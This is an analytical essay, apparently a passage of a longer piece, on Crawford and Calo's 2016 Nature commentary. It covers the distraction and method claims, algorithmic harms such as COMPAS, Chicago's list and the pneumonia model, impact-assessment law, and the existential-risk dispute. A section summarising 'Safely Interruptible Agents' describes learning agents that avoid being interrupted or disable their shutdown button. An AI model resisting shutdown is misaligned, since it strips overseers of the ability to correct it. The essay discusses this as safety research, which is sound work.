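# Crawford and Calo's "blind spot in AI research" argument

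## What the 2016 commentary said and what it answered

*There is a blind spot in AI research* is a three-page commentary that Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo published in *Nature* in October 2016. Crawford was then a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Calo was a law professor at the University of Washington. They wrote that hospitals, courtrooms and other central institutions were already using AI systems, but that there were no agreed methods for assessing the systems' effects on people over time. To address this blind spot, they proposed "social-systems analysis", which would study an AI system's effects on all parties, from its conception to its regulation.

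The standfirst, the summary sentence under the headline, contains a different charge, that fears about the future of AI are distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems, meaning those already in use on people. That sentence made the piece a standard citation in disputes over whether AI could end humanity. Of the two charges, the method claim is that AI research lacks agreed ways to assess the lasting social effects of deployed systems and needs social-systems analysis. The distraction claim is that concern about future or existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms, the damage deployed systems already do through biased decisions, wrongful targeting or loss of privacy.

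### The White House workshops

The commentary appeared online on 13 October, a day after the White House published a report on AI, and its authors had helped to organise the events behind that report. In May the White House had announced four public workshops, as Darrow (2016) reported in *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*. Calo's research group, the Tech Policy Lab (2016), co-hosted the opening one, on law and governance, in Seattle. Meetings followed in Washington on AI for social good and in Pittsburgh on safety and control, and in July Crawford co-chaired a symposium in New York on social and economic effects. (The official count is five, because it includes a session at an entrepreneurship summit in Palo Alto that Crawford and Calo leave out.)

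The government report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016), discusses long-term risk briefly and without alarm. Fears about superintelligent machines were not distracting the council, which did not expect "General AI", a system at least as able as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, for decades at least. It judged that such fears "should have little impact on current policy" because government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not they are justified: address the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and fund some research on longer-term capabilities.

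The council also wrote that speakers at the workshops had often cited "apparently biased" risk scores in criminal courts, and it recommended that federal agencies check the efficacy and fairness of any AI they use for consequential decisions about individuals. But it used a footnote to raise the need for a strong research community outside the technical disciplines to examine AI's effects on society, and Crawford and Calo made that need their main point.

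### What people feared and what they had measured

In *Existential Risk* (2013), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. He applied the idea to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that a machine far more capable than people would be hard to control and could take over the world in pursuit of whatever goals it had. Elon Musk and other well-known figures voiced similar fears, and the press covered them.

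AI researchers were less receptive to the idea. The White House received 161 responses to its request for public comments, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to control superintelligent AI, published a selection in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). In one response, Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society for the field, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about Bostrom's prospect and complained that prominent people from other disciplines kept reinforcing it in the media. This is one society's account rather than a survey, but it makes it harder to show that the idea distracted researchers than that it distracted the public.

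Two overlapping research communities formed around these worries. AI ethics focuses on the social effects of AI in use, and AI safety focuses on making AI systems, especially advanced ones, reliable and controllable. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety to philosophers like Bostrom, and ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance in both literatures.

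By the middle of 2016 the evidence of present harms was real but scattered. Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study, which Crawford and Calo cite, found that Google searches for first names common among black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-records searches. In 2015 users discovered that Google's photo app had labelled black people as gorillas. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software many judges use to estimate the risk of reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white ones. People outside the companies concerned made all three discoveries, which were of errors and skewed outputs. ProPublica's reporters did follow defendants over time, but they did so to check the scores against who was later charged with new crimes. None of the three findings measured how the software's output then affected people's lives,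 which is the kind of knowledge that is missing, according to the method claim.

Crawford had already used some of this evidence in June, in a New York Times opinion essay titled *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (Crawford, 2016). She began with the warnings of Musk and Bostrom and dismissed them as "hand-wringing" and "a distraction from the very real problems" of AI today. She discussed the gorilla labels and the risk scores, and she also cited Nikon cameras that read Asian faces as blinking and Hewlett-Packard webcams that had trouble recognising people with dark skin.

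Her evidence of distraction was weaker. She wrote that the warnings had attracted millions of dollars and produced many conferences. But she gave no comparable figure for research on biased software, and a conference on superintelligence does not by itself mean that anyone stopped studying courtroom software. She also offered a social explanation, in a passage that the website Boing Boing reproduced. She argued that the loudest voices in the debate belonged to affluent white men, for whom a superior machine might be the biggest threat, while people who faced bias already had enough threats. This explanation concerns whose fears set the agenda, and it could be right even if no researcher changed topic.

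The claim about method has a separate precedent. In September 2016 Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of Simply Secure, called for a research field to measure the social and economic effects of current AI systems. The passage in Boing Boing's *We need a new science of measurement* makes this case without mentioning superintelligence.

### Two claims, one argument

The body of the *Nature* commentary can be set out in five steps.

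1. Physicians, lenders, employers, law firms and judges already use AI systems to guide decisions.
2. In some of these settings the downsides fall disproportionately on groups already at a disadvantage because of race, gender or income.
3. Nobody has agreed methods for assessing the sustained effects of such systems on human populations.
4. People have so far responded to social and ethical worries about AI by complying with rules, by designing for values and by running thought experiments. All of these are valuable, but even together they are not enough.
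5. Researchers therefore need a fourth approach, social-systems analysis, and governments, foundations and companies should invest much more in it.

This is a modest argument for the method claim. Crawford and Calo object that institutions are adopting AI without finding out whether it decides worse than people do. They do not say that it does, and they grant that it may help to detect and reduce human prejudice.

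The distraction claim appears only in the standfirst, and none of the argument's five steps depends on it. The body comes closest to it in a remark that hypothetical situations have "dominated the public debate" about AI's social impacts over the previous few years. Crawford and Calo give no count of articles, grants or researchers to support that remark, and even if it is true, it doesn't show that researchers were distracted. They would also need to show that researchers take their topics from the public debate and that the people working on remote risks would otherwise have studied deployed systems, but they don't argue for either.

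One passage in the body weakens the standfirst's claim that fear of superintelligence distracts researchers from present harms. Crawford and Calo observe that many researchers reject the "technological singularity" (the moment when machines surpass human intelligence), yet even these researchers support putting relatively untested AI into social institutions. If people who don't fear superintelligence also neglect present harms, that fear cannot be the whole cause of the neglect, and may not be much of it. Crawford and Calo partly attribute the spread of such systems to the "enthusiasm of AI researchers", which explains the blind spot at least as well as distraction does. None of this weakens the method claim.

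Editors often write standfirsts, so the wording may not be Crawford and Calo's. But the standfirst attributes the claim to both of them by name, and Crawford had made the same claim in a signed piece in June.

### The three existing responses

Crawford and Calo call the most common response "deploy and comply". A company releases a system and takes basic steps to meet industry best practice or the law, to avoid scrutiny from government, the press or anyone else. Their examples include Google, which adjusted its image-recognition software after the gorilla labels, and Facebook, which removed the famous photograph of Kim Phúc fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook had a rule against pictures of nude children, and it made an exception after a public backlash. Their account of the Facebook case involves a content rule but no AI system. They also include the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft,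 Amazon, IBM and others had formed the month before to develop shared standards.

Crawford and Calo concede that this approach brings short-term benefits, but object that it can be ad hoc and reactive, and that industry efforts fall short without enough critics and independent contributors. Companies remain fairly free to try out their systems on the public, with no sustained research on even the near-term effects. The White House council also discussed the gorilla labels, and suggested that extensive testing of how the software labels human faces could have prevented them. Such testing would help with the next photo app, but it would not reveal how an AI system changes a courtroom over five years. The objection fits the Partnership less well than the other examples, since the Partnership tried to get ahead of problems and, as Crawford and Calo note, was inviting ethicists and civil-society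 organisations to join.

Crawford and Calo are most favourable to "values in design", and want AI developers to use its methods more. Batya Friedman, Helen Nissenbaum and other scholars of technology had developed ways to identify the people a product will affect, find out what they care about through focus groups and similar techniques, and build those values into the design, whether of a phone app or a driverless car. But Crawford and Calo say these methods often start from the assumption that somebody will build the system, and are less help in deciding whether to build it at all or in recognising that a prototype is still too unreliable for a hospital or a court. For example, a team could consult every prospective user of a sentencing tool about privacy and fairness without ever asking whether the court should have one.

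Crawford and Calo's examples of thought experiments are machine takeover, for which they cite Bostrom's book, and the trolley problem. In that 1967 puzzle, a runaway trolley is heading for five men, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down another track where only one person is at risk. Commentators had applied it to driverless cars that might have to choose whom to hit. Crawford and Calo call this a narrow frame for moral reasoning, and this is their most persuasive point because they list the questions it leaves out. They ask whether a society should invest massively in autonomous cars or in public transport. They also ask how safe such a car must be before it may drive on public roads, what tools should be used to decide that, and how it will affect congestion, the environment and jobs.

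Crawford and Calo make this case only for the trolley problem. They extend it to the "robot apocalypse" in half a sentence, by a weak analogy. Philosophers use the trolley problem to probe moral judgement, whereas Bostrom's argument is about what advanced machines might do. Answering him requires showing that the outcome he warns about is unlikely or too remote to act on now, which a complaint about narrow framing doesn't do.

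### A safety paper under the heading of compliance

Another of Crawford and Calo's examples of "deploy and comply" doesn't fit the category. They write that Google has proposed a "red button" that researchers could press if an AI system seemed to be getting out of control. They are referring to a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

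*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, assumes that a machine has a shutdown button and examines what the machine learns when people press it. The paper deals with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In one example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains when the robot goes out, and a person shuts it down and carries it back in, so it earns nothing. This lowers the expected reward for fetching a box to 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors even though its owners want it to fetch boxes. Another agent might learn to disable the button.

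"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behaviour and keeping it out of what the agent learns about the task. An agent is safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it still learns to act as though it would never be interrupted again. The paper proves that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property under suitable conditions, because it values each step by the best next action available, whatever the agent actually does next. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, learns from the action actually taken, so interruptions affect its estimates, but a simple modification prevents this.

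This is clearly long-term safety research. Orseau and Armstrong cite Bostrom's book for the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown, and offer a proof about an idealised agent as a counterexample. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presented the work as a step towards machines that do not resist correction. In his submission to the White House, which MIRI reprinted, Bostrom named interruptibility as one of four research topics with special promise for "addressing long term concerns".

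Crawford and Calo had some reason to group the paper with a hasty repair to a photo app. Business Insider had presented it as work by a Google-owned laboratory to make sure people could shut down learning machines. Armstrong stressed, in the Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016), that the idea had applications for many current agents. Even so, the pairing is odd, because the paper is a mathematical proof about learning algorithms.

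More likely, their scheme had no other category for it. They put speculation about machine takeover under thought experiments and the engineering that grew out of it under corporate compliance, so technical research on long-term risk never appears as a separate response. That is a serious gap in a piece whose standfirst blames fears about the future for misdirecting researchers. The paper is also hard to classify as being about either future fears or deployed systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now includes interruptibility among its principles, with practical guidance for companies that build or use AI agents.

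## Social-systems analysis and the cases used to argue for it

Crawford and Calo define social-systems analysis as an approach that "thinks through all the possible effects of AI systems on all parties" at the conception, design, deployment and regulation stages. They give no protocol beyond that, so readers have to work out what an analyst would do from the questions attached to the examples.

At conception, the analyst asks whether anyone should build the system. At the design stage, Crawford and Calo want researchers to start by finding out how inequalities in money, information and basic services between communities affect the data a system learns from. Once a system is in use, the analyst asks what it changes. For example, the app AiCure tracks whether patients take their medicine and sends the record to their doctors, which may affect the relationship between doctor and patient. At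 the regulation stage, the analyst asks who may demand an explanation. Big investors have a right to understand the financial decisions that people and algorithms make for them, while people who apply for small loans often never learn why a lender turned them down.

"All parties" includes people who neither bought the system nor use it, such as residents of a neighbourhood where police act on its predictions. The analyst also asks whether risks and rewards are evenly distributed. No single discipline covers all this, so Crawford and Calo propose drawing on philosophy, law, sociology, anthropology and science-and-technology studies, among others.

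Crawford and Calo never say what finding would justify not building a system. Their examples suggest two possible grounds. History may have distorted the data too badly to support the prediction, or the money might do more good elsewhere, such as on public transport instead of driverless cars. Their Chicago case also provides a third ground, which they don't mention, that an institution may have no useful way to act on a prediction.

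### Chicago's list

Crawford and Calo write that Chicago used algorithm-generated "heat maps" to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting, and that a new study had found the maps ineffective. But Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, studied the Strategic Subjects List, not a map. The list held the names of 426 people when the Chicago police introduced it in March 2013. The mistake may come from the list's nickname, which appears in the title of mathbabe's blog post *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (August 2016). The correct description would have made the example stronger, because police use a map to decide where to send officers, whereas a list puts named people under suspicion.

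A simple model produced the first list. For each person with an arrest record, it counted how many people arrested alongside them had later died by homicide, and how many victims were one shared arrest further away. It used these two counts to estimate the person's own risk of becoming a homicide victim, but the police treated the people on the list as "persons of interest".

The police would not assign people to the list at random, which would have been the cleanest test. But they had adjusted the list by hand, and some districts had more high scorers than others, so many people with similar scores were left off. Saunders and colleagues drew a comparison group from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim. They weighted this group to resemble the people on the list in age, arrest history and risk score, and compared both groups' outcomes over a year.

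The list did not measurably protect anyone. People on it became victims of shootings and homicides about as often as the comparison group, and the city's homicide rate, which was already falling, fell no faster. Only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were on the list. Officers were 50% more likely to file a contact card, which records an encounter, for people on the list. They also arrested nine people on the list for shootings, compared with five in the comparison group. After adjustment, Saunders and colleagues estimated that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, though this estimate is based on very few people.

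Crawford and Calo's summary, that the technique brought more police attention without reducing crime, is therefore accurate, but it doesn't show that biased data caused the failure. Commanders received no specific guidance on what to do with the names, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the 48 management presentations that the researchers watched. The police said that after a shooting they looked at people on the list as possible suspects. Saunders and colleagues could not tell whether this kind of prediction cannot work or whether the department had never developed a way to use it. The department could have asked at the start, without any knowledge of machine learning, what it would do for a person at high risk of being killed. It might have found that it had no answer, which is a good reason not to build a system.

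When the evaluation came out, the police announced that they were already using version 5. Neither they nor RAND, the think tank where Saunders and her co-authors worked, evaluated versions 2 to 5, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). By July 2018 the programme had scored 399,412 people, because it covered everyone arrested in a four-year period. That could include people arrested for driving offences, but not gunshot victims with no arrest record. The model counted arrests that had never led to a conviction. The police left the scores unchanged for nearly two and a half years and shared them with the sheriff, prosecutors and the mayor's office. One district commander guessed that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data listed 16.3% as confirmed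 members. The police ended the programme on 1 November 2019.

This is much of what a social-systems analysis ought to find, and the inspector general's staff found it by ordinary means, through interviews, internal directives and a check of the data. But by then the police had been using the models for about seven years.

Crawford and Calo also ask whether the police use similar techniques to identify officers likely to commit misconduct. In the study they cite, Saunders and colleagues mention a 2009 attempt to flag problem officers, which set its threshold on the assumption that missing a bad officer is as harmful as flagging a good one. They recommend that developers of predictive policing weigh the same trade-off and consider what the police will do to the people who are flagged.

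### The pneumonia model

The hospital case is weaker evidence about deployed systems. It involves a machine-learning technique for predicting which patients would develop pneumonia complications. The technique gave doctors no instruction to send people with asthma home, although Crawford and Calo say that it "instructed doctors" to do so.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, revisited a research project from the mid-1990s. The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One program learned readable rules from patient records, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The program did not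 separate the effect of asthma from the effect of treatment, so the benefit of intensive care showed up as a benefit of asthma. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent these patients home without the care that was keeping them alive.

Crawford and Calo explain this slightly differently, writing that asthma patients rarely appeared in the records of people who "required further care". But these patients were in the data, which correctly showed that they had survived. The data lacked information about what would have happened to them without intensive care.

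The project's most accurate model was a neural network. On one dataset it scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern too, and they decided not to use it on patients. They knew several ways to repair that error, but they worried that they might miss others because they couldn't see what the network had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment that made pregnancy look protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead because they could correct the weight on asthma directly.

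Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the same period. It learned the asthma pattern again and also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering risk, probably for similar reasons. An expert could see these terms in the model and delete them. This test also used old records, so no patient's care depended on the result.

In the only medical case that Crawford and Calo work through, researchers kept an unsafe model away from patients without using a social-systems analysis. This counts against the suggestion that researchers can't use existing methods to tell when a prototype is too unreliable for a hospital. The case does support Crawford and Calo's point about the history of data, because a person can't tell from the numbers alone that the asthma rule is dangerous and has to know how hospitals treat people with asthma.

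### Advertisements and risk scores

Sweeney's study did examine a system in public use. She searched for 2,184 full names on Google and on the news site Reuters, which carried advertisements supplied by Google. On Reuters, 60% of the advertisements from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, used the word "arrest" when the first name was one given mostly to black babies. For names given mostly to white babies the figure was 48%. The ratio between them is the 25% that Crawford and Calo report, so that number describes the wording of one company's advertisements on a news site, and they were wrong to attribute it to Google searches. (On Google's own site the figures were 92% and 80%.)

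Google and Instant Checkmate denied racial profiling, according to Privacy International's *Embedded racism determines online advertising placement*, and outsiders could not see enough of Google's system to find the cause. Google's auction favoured advertisements that had performed well before, so the public's clicks could have produced the pattern without anyone intending it.

The dispute over criminal risk scores shows more clearly why better engineering may not be enough. COMPAS is a commercial product that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years, counting every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged 45% of black defendants and 23%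 of white ones. Among people who did reoffend, it missed 28% of black defendants and 48% of white ones. A reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a processing mistake that had raised the calculated overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but it had little effect on these error rates.

Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high score meant much the same thing whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own figures largely support this, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants that COMPAS flagged went on to reoffend. ProPublica answered that things look very different to the defendants, especially those the score wrongly marks as future criminals.

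Both sides had their sums right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how this could be, using an equation that holds for any score that sorts people into high and low risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the precision, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the miss rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

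Suppose a score has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 for each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The score flags 300 of them, and because only 60% of the people it flags reoffend, it also flags 200 of the 500 who don't, or 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The score flags 180 of them and 120 of the 700 who don't reoffend, or about 17%. Although the precision and miss rate are the same for both groups, people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

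In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. As long as these rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no algorithm can have the same precision, miss rate and false positive rate for both groups, though a better one could make fewer mistakes overall. If a programmer forces both error rates to match, precision will be lower for the group that reoffends less, which means a flag will more often be wrong for its members.

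Somebody therefore has to decide which inequality to accept, and the choice depends on how a court uses the score. A false positive does serious harm if a high score leads to a longer sentence, but may be a benefit if it leads to extra support. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Crawford similarly said in a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast that "there is no quick technical fix to bias."

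The equation also takes *p* as given, but its measured value depends on how the data were produced. ProPublica measured reoffending by new arrests and charges, so if police watch one group more closely, its recorded rate will rise even when its behaviour is the same.

Arithmetic can still help a court decide whether to use a score at all. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines COMPAS's predictions of violent crime. In the Broward data, the reoffending rate for violent crime was 17.3% and the predictions had a precision of 47%. At a rate of 2%, within the range the paper treats as typical for violent felony arrests before trial, the projected precision falls to 8%. A court that detained everyone flagged would then hold about 12 people for each offence it prevented. A social-systems analysis could show how detention affects those people and their families, but it would not settle how many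 detentions one prevented crime is worth.

### From proposal to procedure

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre that Crawford and Whittaker had founded in New York, turned part of the idea into a procedure for public agencies. The two described it in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, written with Dillon Reisman and Jason Schultz. An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented review of an automated system's likely effects on people, usually made before anyone uses it. Under the framework, an agency would review a system's effects on fairness and justice before acquiring it, tell the public about its plans and invite comments. Outside researchers could track the effects over time, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use.

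This is the closest of the later procedures to the 2016 proposal. The people affected take part, independent researchers continue monitoring, and the agency can withdraw before buying anything. But it was a recommendation with no legal force, and it covered only government, while Crawford and Calo had also worried about private employers, lenders and law firms.

Canada made assessments compulsory for its federal departments with the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019. A department must answer a questionnaire about the project, its data and the decisions it affects, and must publish the results before the system goes into use. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels, ranging from brief, easily reversed effects to permanent ones. Higher levels bring stricter duties on expert review, explanation and human involvement, and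 at the top two levels a person must make the final decision.

The directive covers much of what Crawford and Calo wanted to know, including where the data came from, and it gives people a right to an explanation. But the department assesses its own project, and the score mainly determines which safeguards it must add. A high score does not by itself mean the department should abandon the system.

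The European Union's AI Act imposes a narrower duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess how their use of a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights. Organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must do the same. The assessment describes how, when and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to those groups, the arrangements for human oversight and the plan if something goes wrong. The law firm Freshfields notes that the duty excludes critical infrastructure, and that the assessment must be completed before the system is first used. An ordinary private employer that sorts job applicants with AI does not have to carry out an assessment, although hiring was among Crawford and Calo's first examples.

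No one has to comply with Article 27 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), an amending law, delayed the rules on high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the date for the uses Article 27 covers moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Article 27 leaves out much of the 2016 proposal. It does not require the user to consult the people affected, admit outside researchers, examine the social history of the data (the Act gives developers separate duties on data quality and bias), or consider whether the system should exist. European legislators decide that last question for whole categories of systems, through the Act's list of banned practices, which includes predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The list can grow. The amending law added AI systems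 that make intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

### No stopping rule

The main objection to a social-systems analysis is that nobody could finish it. An analyst of Chicago's list could study the people on it, their families, their neighbours, the officers who visit them and the businesses on their street, and still not cover "all possible effects" on "all parties". The proposal includes no method for measuring an effect or for weighing one party's gain against another's loss.

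In the Chicago study, Saunders and colleagues thought that the extra arrests for shootings "may have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators". Crawford and Calo, summarising the same study, wrote that certain people had become more likely to be targeted by the police. Both descriptions fit the data, and an analyst who had worked through all four stages would still have to choose between them.

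Crawford and Calo complained that no agreed methods existed, but two teams could follow their description of social-systems analysis, study different effects of the same system and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. This objection counts against their claim that social-systems analysis, as they described it, would fill the gap, but not against their claim that such methods are lacking. It would be unfair to expect a full method from a three-page commentary, and they were asking funders to pay for developing one.

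Canada's directive comes closest to an answer, with a finite questionnaire, a score that serves as a rough measure, and fixed weights for combining the answers. But officials chose those weights in advance, and some are plainly rules of thumb. For example, a department that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions has its risk score reduced by 15%. The AI Now framework relies on public argument to weigh effects, which suits a dispute like the one over COMPAS better than a formula does, but may favour people with time to take part. Article 27 sets a stopping point with a short list of items, but leaves the measuring and weighing to the organisation that wants to use the system.

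The EU procedure is also weak on lasting effects, which were Crawford and Calo's original concern. An organisation must update its assessment when it considers that one of the listed factors has changed, but this relies on the organisation itself to notice the change, and it may not. Chicago's police, for example, left their scores out of date for more than two years.

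## How the argument is used and answered in disputes over existential risk

The commentary came out while writers in MIT Technology Review were arguing over superintelligence. On 20 September 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued in the magazine that experts do not see superintelligent machines as a threat to humanity. He relied on a one-question survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 193 of its fellows when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence", and 80 answered. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never happen.

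The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied on 2 November in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom had put the second question to leading AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. That figure combines ordinary harm with catastrophe, so it is not an estimate of extinction. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was still worried. Bostrom's argument does not assume that superintelligence is close, and Dafoe and Russell pointed out that nobody ignores climate change just because its worst effects are decades away.

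They were arguing about whether to worry, not whether worry had drawn anyone away from other work. But the exchange showed that many versions of the distraction claim assume a distant risk can wait.

### Who cites the commentary

In his law-review primer *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), Calo wrote that disproportionate attention to an "AI apocalypse" could distract policymakers from more immediate harms and discourage investment in research on AI's present social effects. His footnote quotes the standfirst of his article with Crawford, so he was content to stand by that sentence, whoever wrote it. In the standfirst, fears "are distracting researchers", while in Calo's own, more cautious wording in the primer, they have "the potential to distract policymakers".

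Calo thought the best argument was opportunity cost, but he conceded that even a remote chance of catastrophe deserves some attention. He called the chance remote partly on the grounds that nothing in the AI literature pointed the way towards fully modelling even a lower mammal's intelligence, a claim that is now dated.

The commentary's place in the wider dispute owes more to people trying to end that dispute. A week before the commentary appeared, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute proposed a truce in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, arguing that some measures address both near and distant dangers (Baum, 2016). In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) named the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". His representative presentist is Crawford, but he quotes her New York Times essay and does not cite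 the commentary. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, do cite it, alongside Etzioni's article, as an example of the near-term camp calling long-term concerns overblown and a distraction. That describes the standfirst fairly but leaves out the claim about method, which takes up most of the commentary.

In 2023 the distraction claim spread far beyond these readers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety followed with a statement, signed by some of the field's leading experts, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics answered both with the charge Crawford and Calo had made in 2016. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru called the extinction narrative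 a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in face recognition, criticised the focus on existential risk in her book *Unmasking AI*, and Meredith Whittaker also argued that it was a distraction.

The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* compared warnings about existential risk to "a magician's sleight of hand". It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

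Crawford's own position moved slightly. In *To Solve the AI Problem, Rely on Policy, Not Technology*, an interview with Issues in Science and Technology from when GPT-4 was new, she called talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "an enormous distraction" from how AI systems work and the harm they could do. In 2016 she had criticized people who feared superintelligence, and her complaint now also covered people who were excited about it. She added an explanation that the commentary lacks, which is that people who think of a system as magical tend to assume nobody can understand or regulate it. She also recommended social-systems analysis, which she said she had developed with Calo.

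### The case for distraction

The most careful version of the claim starts from limits on attention. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed out in response to the extinction statement that governments pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many problems. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so attention tends to concentrate on the same problems. Richards and colleagues objected to making research on extinction a global priority, though not to the research itself, because prioritising it would take time and money from work on privacy, biased decisions, labour and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments.

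They add that a rule written for one danger can make another harder to deal with. For example, a government worried about an AI system escaping human control might restrict the open release of models and their training data. But open release helps outsiders examine models and smaller firms compete with large ones. This is a stronger point than the one about crowded agendas, because the conflict would remain even if legislators had unlimited time.

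Companies may also find distant risks more comfortable than present ones. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, argue that superintelligence doesn't threaten a firm's current business, because profits are safe if the machines stay under control and no longer matter if they don't. A company can fund safety research, look responsible and avoid answering for harm it is doing now.

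But companies can also benefit from the distraction claim, because a firm that wants to build more capable models without interference has a reason to play down warnings about them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserve full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions about AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the argument from limited attention, is a vice president at Google. The motives of either side are therefore poor evidence of which risks are real.

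The last part of the case concerns who gets heard. The *Nature* editorial complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the debate and shut out other views. Loi and colleagues give the example of a fellowship programme run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, which placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about existential risk gained access to power. To show that this distracted the senators, Loi and colleagues would also need to show that they neglected something as a result.

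Baum, who takes neither side, provides some of the best support for the critics. If all lives count equally, and future lives could vastly outnumber present ones, then anything that permanently changes the course of civilisation can outweigh almost any current harm. Baum acknowledges that this reasoning can lead people to disregard racial bias in criminal sentencing. Such people have considered both problems and chosen one, so "distraction" is the wrong word for what they are doing. Their critics have to argue with them about ethics, and counting grants or articles won't settle that disagreement.

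### The argument set out in premises

Critics have mostly made the distraction claim in interviews, speeches and opinion pieces. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it as a formal argument, drawing on the *Nature* editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and a news report that quoted Gebru.

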